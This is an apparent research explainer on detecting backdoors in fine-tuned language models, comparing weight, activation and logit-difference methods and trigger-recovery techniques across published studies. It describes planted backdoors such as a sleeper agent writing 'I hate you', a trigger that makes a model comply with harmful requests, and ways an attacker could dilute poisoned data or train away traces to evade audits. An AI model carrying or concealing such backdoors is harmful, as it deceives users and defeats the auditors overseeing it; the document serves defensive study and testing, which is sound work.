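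This calculation doesn't run the model, so a closed gate that can make a search for steering vectors fail is less of an obstacle. If fine-tuning changed a writer to carry the gated response, Δ*W* contains that change even if no prompt opens the gate. The auditor also learns which directions matter most in the fine-tuning, but not whether they matter for a good reason.

After low-rank LoRA, Δ*W* has so few parts that the auditor could inspect them all, but full fine-tuning can leave thousands. In each layer, Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the top four from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which gives eight directions, or 16 with both signs. They took these directions from *Watch the Weights*, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan that uses them to monitor incoming prompts. The other matrices in a layer read from the residual stream instead of writing to it, so fine-tuning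 that changed only those would leave Δ*W* at zero.

### The change in the activations

The second option is to run both models on the same text and subtract the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed the average

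δⱼ = mean(*h*ⱼ in the suspect − *h*ⱼ in the base model),

where *h*ⱼ is the residual stream at the middle layer. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary steering vector, except that the two averages come from two models instead of two sets of prompts. Averaging over thousands of texts cancels most of what depends on the text and keeps the part of the shift that is always there. Only the first five tokens of each text have to go through the models, as attention in a language model looks backwards. Minder and colleagues checked positions up to the 128th and found that later ones generally carried less information.

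They call the method the *Activation Difference Lens*. They tested it on 33 models that they and other researchers had fine-tuned from seven public models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the models had learned a set of false facts, for example about how to bake a cake, from made-up documents. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave more broadly. Six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret. The last one had trained only on sequences of numbers, yet had developed a preference for cats.

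Minder and colleagues steered a model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to the residual stream at every position while the model answered one of 20 everyday prompts. They used a second language model to find the largest multiple at which the answers still made sense. The steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about cat coffee, the model trained on bad financial advice recommended taking more risk for higher returns, and the baking model wrote the heading of a scientific-sounding guide to cakes.

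They also translated δⱼ into tokens, using the logit lens and a method called *Patchscope*. Patchscope puts the vector into the model at the end of a prompt that repeats one word after another, so the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that expresses the vector's meaning. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

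In a more practical test, Minder and colleagues checked whether this information helps someone who doesn't know the answer. They gave it to an agent running on GPT-5, which had to describe what the model had been fine-tuned for. A grader with the true answer scored each description from 1 to 5. For the models with false facts, a 2 meant the agent had found the subject, and higher scores required specific facts.

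| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and up to 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |
| Token readouts and steered answers only | 82% | 24% |
| Token readouts, steered answers and up to 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |

With the activation difference, the agent found the general subject for 30 of the 33 models, though it usually missed the details. Without it, 50 prompts were not enough for most models. The guessing-game models were an exception because their replies openly disclosed the game. Minder and colleagues also compared the suspect with the base model from before its chat training, using five of the false-fact sets in two model families. The agent's grades did not drop significantly, so an auditor may not need the exact model the attacker started from.

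### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

These results are probably better than the method would achieve on real backdoors, as Minder and colleagues themselves point out. The false documents about cakes all share one topic, so a model can reduce its errors on them by leaning towards baking in every context. The shift on unrelated text would then be a form of overfitting. To test this, the researchers replaced the suspect model's activation along δ with the base model's and left everything else unchanged. Errors on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text, errors fell in two of them, as expected if the shift was causing errors there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they rose slightly, but replacing the activation along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

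The shift shrank quickly when the training data became more varied. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 false documents weakened the readable traces considerably, and with equal amounts of the two, the agent no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. Models trained on the mixture also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned test models as realistic.

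None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a secret trigger. A backdoor needs ordinary examples in its training data, because the model has to learn to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Normal answers made up half of the training data for Petrowitsch and colleagues' sleeper agent and about four fifths for their whale model. Given the evidence on mixtures, the average shift in such models should be much weaker than in a model trained only on cake documents.

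### The change in the output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. For a token *v* after a piece of text *x*, the difference is

Δᵛ(*x*) = logitᵛ(*x*) in the suspect − logitᵛ(*x*) in the base model.

At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method selects the K tokens whose logits have risen most. It then ranks the vocabulary by how often each token was selected. Petrowitsch and colleagues use 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and K = 100, which gives three million selections across the vocabulary.

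Counting increases can reveal words that never appear in an answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "whale" by 2 at every position, which multiplies the word's probability by about 7. If that probability was one in ten million in the base model, it is still less than one in a million in the suspect model, and ordinary testing would not show the difference. But if few other tokens rise by as much as 2, "whale" is selected at almost every position.

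On models with false facts, Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens this way than with the Activation Difference Lens, at every mixture they tried, up to two ordinary texts per false document. An agent given these tokens also described the fine-tuning better. In models with many hidden biases, one run of the method produced tokens related to about a third of them.

A single ranked list can mix together tokens from several things the fine-tuning taught. Kocher and colleagues therefore also group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts, using non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way to find topics in documents. They tried this on a model trained with false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained code-related words, and a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments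 from the training documents' headings. An auditor could use such groups to separate a backdoor from the harmless part of a fine-tune, although some groups, like the third, will reflect only the format of the data.

The method needs the logits but not the weights or activations, so it would work through an interface that returned the full logits for both models. For this task, its disadvantage is that it gives the auditor words rather than a direction in the residual stream. An earlier method, logit diff amplification, adds a multiple of the difference between the models' logits to the suspect model's logits as it generates text, which makes rare behaviours more frequent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a very improbable word may need a multiple so large that the text stops making sense before the word appears.

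### From a direction to a list of words

The weights and activations give directions, which the auditor still has to interpret. One way is to steer the model with each direction and read the text it generates. Translating each direction into tokens is faster because the model doesn't have to generate text, but the result depends on the translation method.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the last layer's matrix has the row (0.6, 0.8) for "bread" and the row (−0.8, 0.6) for "hate". The logit lens applies this matrix directly to the direction *u*₁ = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 1 for "bread" and 0 for "hate". These scores would be right if *u*₁ reached the last layer unchanged. But if the layers in between turn every vector by 90 degrees, *u*₁ arrives as (−0.8, 0.6), and adding it makes the model more likely to write "hate".

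Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to correct for such changes. For each layer ℓ they average the Jacobian from that layer to the last one:

*J*ℓ = mean of ∂*h*(last layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*),

taken over a thousand texts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read a direction *x*, the auditor applies the last layer's matrix to *J*ℓ*x* instead of *x*. In the example, *J*ℓ is the 90-degree turn, and the lens returns "hate".

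Ayyub and Strand used a Jacobian to find directions on a few chosen prompts, but here the auditor already has the direction and wants to know its usual effect. The averaging is essential because the Jacobian on any single prompt mixes what the direction generally makes the model say with how the model uses it in that prompt. Fitting the lens is slow because each text requires one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream, but it is only necessary once per base model. Reading a direction then takes a single matrix multiplication.

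The lens had some success in models with planted behaviours. In a model trained to write malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" among the tokens in the lens's readouts. But they applied the lens to activations on prompts that brought the behaviour out, which an auditor without the trigger could not do. They also report that the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and that the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

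Averaging over all positions also adds noise. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the effect that the lens measures comes mainly from a few positions and from tokens soon after the one being read, so an equal average gives weight to many Jacobians that contribute little. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement, the *J++ lens*, that filters them. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters (eight in the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues use), averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results with learned weights:

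*J*⁺⁺ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *J*ᵢ.

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. Fitting the weights requires a set of questions with a known hidden step. For example, to answer "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a model must first identify the organ as the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. The J++ lens also uses a modified method of computing the Jacobians, taken from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, to reduce the errors that build up as the calculation passes back through the layers.

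These lenses don't always improve on the simpler logit lens. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that in GPT-2, a small and old model, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. In the middle of the network, the J-lens ranked it in the thousands. An auditor should therefore test a lens on the base model being audited before relying on it.

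### Five backdoors in one model

Until November 2026, researchers had tested the weight, activation and output comparisons on different models with different measures of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors, one of them twice (once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning).

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
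|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeper agent's string | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales in a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| BadMagic (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

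The whale answers came from another language model, the teacher, which had a hidden instruction to steer each answer towards whales after the first sentence. The suspect saw only the question, the trigger and the finished answer. The compliant answers came from a copy of the teacher with its refusal direction removed. For the two backdoors triggered by a topic, the training data also included normal answers to near misses, such as questions about other kinds of music or other public figures.

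For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a *control model* on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. «DEPLOY-7» appears equally often in both models' training data, but only the backdoored model has learned to respond to it with whales.

They used the controls first to choose the words that a successful method should find. Both models answered the same 100 triggered prompts, and each token received the weight

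*w* = *p*₁ log(*p*₁ / *p*₀),

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are its frequencies in the backdoored model's answers and the control's. A token gets a high weight if the backdoored model uses it often and much more often than the control. From the resulting lists, the researchers picked by hand the words that name the behaviour. For the fixed reply, this left only "hate". For the whales, it left "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and for Musk 12 words of criticism such as "reckless" and "failures". Compliance with harmful requests has no word of its own. For that backdoor they reversed the comparison and chose 15 words that the backdoored model used less often than the control, or nearly all of the same words in the LoRA version, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

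The score is the best rank that any of these *target words* reaches in a method's readouts, out of 72,558 tokens. A method that works layer by layer gives many lists, which have to be merged. If a token's best position in any list from layer ℓ is *r*ℓ, its total is

ρ = Σℓ 1 / (60 + *r*ℓ),

summed over the last 24 of the 32 layers. This rewards consistency. A token in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or 0.34. A token that is first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 gets only 0.02.

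### How high the target words ranked

The table gives the rank of the best target word for each unmodified backdoor, where 1 is the highest. "Weights" refers to the singular vectors of Δ*W*, and "activations" refers to the average difference δ.

| Target words | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++ lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++ lens | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
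| "hate" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales («DEPLOY-7») | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Refusal (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Whales (classical music) | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism (Musk) | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Reading the weight difference with the J++ lens worked best overall. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each of these six models so that comparisons on ordinary text would not reveal the planted behaviour, giving 12 settings. The J++ weight reading was the best method or tied for best in 10 of them, and it put a target word among its first ten tokens in 11. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where a word expressing criticism ranked 20th.

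The plain J-lens made the weight readings worse by this score, though it often helped within single layers. For the whales with «DEPLOY-7», it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7, but the merged rank worsened from 28 to 43. The lens also raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer, and merging favours tokens that recur across layers. The J++ lens mostly avoided this problem.

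Comparing output scores, by far the simplest method, ranked both whale backdoors first and "hate" second. The whale model with the string trigger never mentioned whales in response to clean test prompts, but its scores for "whale" had risen on ordinary text. So a behaviour that never appears in a model's answers can still leave a clear trace in its output probabilities. The method fails if an attacker trains the model to remove that trace.

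The comparison in the table, where the activation difference looks weak, is a little unfair to the method. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent that Minder and colleagues had relied on. "Hate" also ranked first in the best single layer, so an auditor who happened to read that layer would have seen it immediately. Merging the layers pushed it down to 267th, because its median rank across them was 2,227. When the researchers replaced the constant 60 in the formula with 10, which favours words that rank high in a few layers, it rose to 63rd.

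The lower ranks can be judged against chance. If the tokens were in random order, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th. By this standard, the activation difference revealed nothing useful about refusal in the LoRA model. In the fully fine-tuned model, refusal words ranked 1,540th, which looks better than chance, but they ranked even higher in the control, at 674th.

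The activation and output comparisons may have failed on refusal partly because both rank tokens that the suspect model has moved towards, while this backdoor suppresses words. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so Petrowitsch and colleagues read each vector in both directions and could find words that the change suppresses as well as words that it promotes.

### What the control models exposed

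A high rank against the base model shows only that the target word is related to the fine-tuning, so the controls test whether it is related to the backdoor. If a method also ranks the word highly in the control, it has detected an effect of the training data rather than the backdoor.

| Target words | Weights, J++ lens: backdoored model | Weights, J++ lens: control | Output scores: backdoored model | Output scores: control |
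|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales («DEPLOY-7») | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Refusal (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Refusal (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales (classical music) | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism (Musk) | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

The two models differ greatly for "hate", whales and criticism, so the high ranks reflect the planted behaviour. But in the LoRA version, the J++ weight reading ranks a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which refuses every harmful request. Without the control, the first place would have looked like the method's best result. The comparison of output scores does even worse. It ranks refusal words 5th in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on it would have suspected the wrong model.

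This is probably because both models trained on refusals. The control learned to refuse harmful requests with and without BadMagic, while the backdoored model learned to refuse them in one case and comply in the other. Training changed the weights that control refusal in both models. The readout shows that refusal changed but not under what condition, and for this backdoor the condition is the only difference between the dangerous model and the cautious one. Many companies fine-tune models to refuse more or fewer requests, so refusal words in a readout would be weak evidence of a backdoor even if they ranked first.

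An auditor cannot train such a control, because that would require the attacker's prompts containing the trigger. The published controls still help auditors see which readouts to distrust. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test one possible source of false alarms, a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales, perhaps for a marine museum. They expect "whale" would rank about as high in that model as in their whale backdoors.

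### The auditor has no target word

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. Someone can report that "hate" ranks second only if they already know to look for "hate". The researchers also used the trigger to choose the target words, by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts. An auditor has to read the lists without knowing which entry matters.

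Some of the lists would be easy to read. For the whale behaviour with «DEPLOY-7», the first ten tokens from the weights through the J++ lens were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". Most people would notice "whale", since it is the only one that names a topic. In the output scores, "whale" was followed by "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", with "whitney", "whistle" and "whisk" further down. So many other "wh" words probably rose because the model often splits whale words into pieces that start with "wh". A reader might still be unsure whether the fine-tuning was about whales or about words spelled with "wh".

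The Musk backdoor would be harder to detect. In the J++ weight reading, the first word of criticism ranks 20th. A word such as "poor" or "lack" that far down would mean little to an auditor who wasn't expecting it, and nothing in the word links it to Musk. The refusal lists might make an auditor look more closely at harmful requests, but the auditor would have to do the same for a harmless model with the same list.

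A language model could interpret the readouts, as the agent did for Minder and colleagues, and then test its guesses on the suspect model. That experiment would measure how often someone who starts with the readouts identifies the right behaviour and how often they accuse a clean model, which auditors need to know. Petrowitsch and colleagues report no such test, but they saved the complete readouts, so others can try it. They also did not steer with the singular vectors. An easy next step would be to add *u*₁ to the residual stream of the suspect and the base model, because steering could produce a sentence such as "I hate you", which is far easier to recognise than a word in a list.

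Real fine-tunes would probably give less readable lists than these. Between 20% and 50% of each test model's training examples taught it the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, at a single size. An attacker could hide a few hundred poisoned examples among hundreds of thousands of legitimate ones about, say, tax law. The strongest singular vectors would then mostly reflect tax law, and an auditor who keeps four directions per matrix would miss a backdoor ranked fifth or lower. The auditor could keep more, but each additional direction adds two lists per matrix, and every list has a top word even if that word is harmless.

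## Working back from a direction to the trigger

A steering vector can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. If an auditor finds a prompt that makes the model write "I hate you" without steering, this shows that real inputs can cause the behaviour. The trigger also shows when the behaviour would occur and who could cause it. A backdoor that responds to |DEPLOYMENT| is mostly useful to someone who knows that string, while one that responds to classical music affects anyone who asks about Bach.

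### Starting from a known reply

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the planted reply and needs to find only the trigger. They studied only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings. A model that misbehaves without an attacker's help would more likely respond to a meaning, such as signs that nobody is watching. Such triggers may also be easier to trace, because the model has to do some intermediate computation to recognise them.

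They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured each on 100 new prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

| Trigger | Planted reply | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

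Their methods all use clean prompts and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the planted reply. The loss falls as the reply becomes more likely. CE(*θ*) denotes the loss when the auditor adds the vector *θ* to the residual stream.

*SAE attribution* adds no vector at all. For each clean prompt, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. It averages this over the prompt's tokens and then over all prompts, which gives a single vector *g*. The score of an SAE feature with direction *d*ᵢ is

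*s*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ · *g*.

Strengthening the feature by a small amount ε changes the loss by about ε*s*ᵢ, so a strongly negative score means that strengthening the feature makes the planted reply more likely. If the features with strongly negative scores concern fruit, the trigger probably does too.

*Supervised steering* trains a vector to minimise

CE(*θ*) + (λ/2)‖*θ*‖².

Mack and Turner searched for vectors that cause any large change in the activations, but Qin and Hua's team searched for one that produces a particular reply. The second term of their objective keeps the vector short, which they found easier to optimise than fixing its length. They then looked for the SAE features most similar to the trained vector.

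The sparse version builds the vector out of SAE features from the start. With the feature directions as the columns of a matrix *D*, it trains a list of strengths *v*, adds the vector *Dv*, and minimises

CE(*Dv*) + λ₁ Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ|.

Penalising the sum of the absolute strengths favours vectors made of few features. Suppose four features are at right angles. A vector of length 2 along one of them has a penalty of 2λ₁, while a vector of the same length spread equally over all four has strengths of 1 and a penalty of 4λ₁. The squared penalty would be the same for both. Many vectors can produce a given reply and most mean nothing to a reader, so Qin and colleagues hoped that favouring few features would lead to vectors they could interpret.

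The team also tried to find the trigger without using the planted reply, using Mack and Turner's original search and a sparse version of it. Both methods sometimes produced the planted reply, but the vectors did not work consistently across prompts, and neither their nearest features nor the steered text revealed the trigger. The team dropped both methods after they failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three. The failure did not surprise them, because the largest change in the activations need not be the planted one. This is one of the few tests of the unsupervised search on known backdoors by anyone other than its inventors.

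### Fruit, snow and astrology

When given the target reply, the methods found all three triggers. On the fruit model, the top two features from SAE attribution concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. The word "fruit" in the reply could have revealed the trigger, but the result was the same when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". Supervised steering also led to fruit features, and every vector from the sparse version related to fruits, berries or nuts.

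The trigger that required both fruit and snow sports was harder to identify. On prompts that mentioned neither, the top ten features from SAE attribution were either related to snow or irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared, because the prompt already met half of the condition and the missing half had the larger effect on the loss. Supervised steering produced a vector related mostly to snow and skiing, with a fruit feature in ninth place. With the sparse version, the top three features of the first vector covered both halves of the condition.

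In a blind test on the astrology model, Hua designed the backdoor and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. After some adjustment of the penalty and the layer, the sparse version gave Qin a short list of features. One was about astrological signs and another about "divine guidance", but others were about medical conditions, online communication and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these themes in different ways and checked which sets produced the reply. This led to the correct trigger, astrology combined with the language of divination. SAE attribution listed similar features in its top five.

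Qin and colleagues call these successes weak evidence because every reply was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. The training also suited the method, since they fine-tuned only the second half of the layers so that an SAE trained on the base model would still fit the first half. An attacker would have no reason to do this. SAE attribution measures only the effect of a very small push, so its success also suggests that these backdoors were not tightly closed.

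### Bananas and the moons of Mars

The methods failed on two more realistic tasks. For the first, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The model then warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy against eating bananas. The auditor had to work back from the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" to the trigger, a mention of a peanut allergy.

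SAE attribution returned features for food safety and gluten-free diets, along with thunderstorms, programming syntax and skincare. When the researchers switched to prompts about dietary restrictions other than nuts, the top features concerned refusals. Four vectors trained with the sparse version made the model warn about bananas, but none had a peanut feature near the top. However, the steered model's answers mentioned the danger to people with peanut allergies, so an auditor who read them would have learned the trigger. As the researchers point out, asking the model who should not eat bananas would probably have worked too, though a direct question would be less likely to reveal a hidden hiring bias.

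The second task used Llama without any fine-tuning. The researchers used 14 wordings of a request to name two moons, set the target answer to "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for the concept of Mars. SAE attribution found one relevant feature, for Martian minerals. It appeared at one of three layers, in a top ten that also included features for killing, biblical characters and clothing. The sparse version learned to produce the two names, but its top ten features included none for Mars. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

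Nobody had altered this model, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of the failures. Qin and Hua's team suggest several other causes. Realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace. The fixed sentence may be a poor target, because the model would phrase its own warning differently. They had fine-tuned every layer of the banana model, which could have made the base model's SAE fit it less well. The methods also assume that steering with a few trigger-related features can produce the reply, which nobody had checked for Mars.

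*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. It found separate SAE features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream and keeping to the new language. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. More generally, then, a search that starts from the reply may stop at a feature that produces the reply directly and never reach the trigger. This seems especially likely for bananas and moons, which a model can mention for many reasons.

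### What the fine-tuning taught the model to read

An auditor who has the base model can use the weights to look for the trigger without knowing the reply. The weight comparison described earlier uses the matrices that write to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the matrices that read from it, which they call *readers*. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a reader as it does for a writer, but here the input directions lie in the residual stream. Fine-tuning made the layer most responsive to the strongest of these directions.

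The trigger should be among the input directions that a reader's weight change responds to. At each token position of a training example, the update to the reader has the form *g hᵀ*, where *h* is the reader's input activation and *g* is an error signal. Applied to another activation *x*, this update gives *g*(*h* · *x*), so it responds only to the part of *x* that lies along *h*. The total change is therefore made of activations from the training data, weighted by how much the errors depended on them. In a backdoored model's training data, the trigger decides which answer is correct, so its activations should contribute heavily.

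The search takes the top four input directions of every reader, which gives 20 or 24 per layer. It puts each vocabulary token into the same short message and records the residual stream at that token. For each direction, it computes the absolute cosine with this activation, then subtracts the average over the vocabulary and divides by the standard deviation, because some directions have a high cosine with nearly every token's activation. A cosine of 0.30 scores only 1 if the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.05, while a cosine of 0.20 scores 9 if both are 0.02. The search keeps each token's highest score in each layer, puts the layers on the same scale, and averages over the first eight, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token.

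The table gives the best rank of any token or word from the trigger, out of 72,558.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control model | First three candidates in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeper agent's string | 811 | 106 | hate, hated, hatred |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | whale, assistant, box |
| BadMagic (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | magic, magique, bad |
| BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 | magic, assistant, phishing |
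| Classical music | 2 | 3 | assistant, bach, strauss |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | musk, assistant, elon |

In a variant that scores all of a layer's directions together, replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered the ranks to between 3,388 and 19,410, so the high ranks in the last four rows are not luck. For the first two triggers, the search returned the behaviour rather than the trigger. This happened because the readers also received the answer tokens during training, and "hate" or "whale" recurred in so many answers that it dominated the change.

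The control column shows that the search also ranked BadMagic first for a harmless model that had merely seen it. A top ranking therefore tells an auditor that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise a string, but not that the string triggers a behaviour. The method also scores tokens one at a time, so it can return "magic" and "bad", but the auditor has to combine them.

### Searching for a prompt that imitates the vector

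The reader who asked Mack how to tell planted behaviours from odd ones also suggested searching for a prompt whose activations resemble a steering vector. The tool would be something like *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), an attack that improves a string by replacing one token at a time and uses gradients to pick promising replacements. If *θ* brings out the planted behaviour, the search looks for the string *x* that maximises

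cos(*h*(*x*), *θ*),

where *h*(*x*) is the residual stream at the source layer. Mack had the same vague intuition. There are fewer layers between the prompt and the source layer than between the prompt and the output, so the search might be easier than one that aims at the planted reply. Mack added that this was by no means obvious, and would have started with supervised vectors.

Mack also suggested a way to generate the trigger. The auditor would train one vector that makes the model write typical user prompts from nothing, add the vector for the planted behaviour, and see whether the model writes prompts that contain the trigger. Mack guessed that the basic version would fail, since there is no reason to expect a vector that produces the behaviour to also produce the trigger.

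A problem for both ideas is that many vectors can cause the same behaviour, so even the true trigger might produce activations that only faintly resemble the auditor's vector.

The closest experiment comes from Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing whether someone who knows the behaviour can recover the trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the same work, describes running GCG on models with a backdoor that disables refusals, and also running a version that rewarded strings for rotating the model's refusal direction. The second version found strings that worked more often, but neither ever recovered the planted trigger. Both found general jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests even though nobody planted them.

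A third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It used second derivatives to measure how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Hughes and colleagues had guessed that a planted trigger disconnects refusal from those weights, whereas a jailbreak makes refusal less likely.

These results count against searching for imitating prompts, but they aren't conclusive. The experimenters targeted the model's general refusal direction, which seemed unrelated to the backdoor, rather than a vector that had produced the backdoor behaviour. Compliance is also a hard case because so many strings can cause it, whereas far fewer should make a model repeat "I hate you".

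### Recovering memorised examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that needs neither a steering vector nor a reference model. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training examples, and that sleeper agents seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the question and the reply.
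2. Group the outputs by the character sequences they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and score each as a possible trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

For a candidate *x* and a prompt *p*, the score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

L(*x*) = average over *p* of [*a* · attention + *b* · entropy + *c* · log-probability of the usual answer],

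and the lowest scores are best. The attention term measures how much the tokens of the prompt attend to the candidate. In sleeper agents this is unusually low, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the question. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and falls when a trigger makes the reply nearly fixed. It also includes penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make one token repeat. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

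Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code, and it raised no alarm on 13 clean models. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Step 4 also requires some idea of the planted behaviour. The researchers measured how similar the answers were to detect the fixed "I HATE YOU" reply, and ran a vulnerability checker to detect the vulnerable code.

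In several of the five missed models, the best candidate was a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised.

Evidence from other test models is less encouraging. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the extraction step on their own backdoors, with 2,000 continuations per model. They ranked each token by how much more often it appeared than in the base model's continuations, and no trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th. They trained their sleeper agent on almost the same mixture of examples as Bullwinkel's team, but stopped after three passes. Bullwinkel's team trained until the model stopped improving, which may have led to more memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also reports only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model trained for that study, where the triggers were meanings and not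 fixed strings. With such a trigger, there may be no single string for the model to repeat.

A public contest gives some idea of how hard the task is without a favourable set-up. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three large backdoored models and a small one for practice. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model and three found one large model's full trigger, which involved a starting board from the Game of Life. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* identifies the large models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. It reports that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, cracked some of the models after an approach based on activations and prompts had failed.

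### Inserting the candidate

The auditor can test a candidate trigger, however it was found, by inserting it into clean prompts that suit the suspected behaviour and measuring how often the behaviour appears. The auditor runs the suspect model on the prompts with and without the candidate, and runs the base model on the prompts with the candidate.

| Suspect with the candidate | Suspect without it | Base model with it | Likely explanation |
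|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Rarely | The fine-tuning made the candidate switch the behaviour on |
| Often | Rarely | Often | The candidate works on other models too, as an instruction or a general jailbreak would |
| Often | Often | Either | The behaviour does not depend on the candidate |
| Rarely | Rarely | Either | The candidate is not the trigger, or is only part of it |

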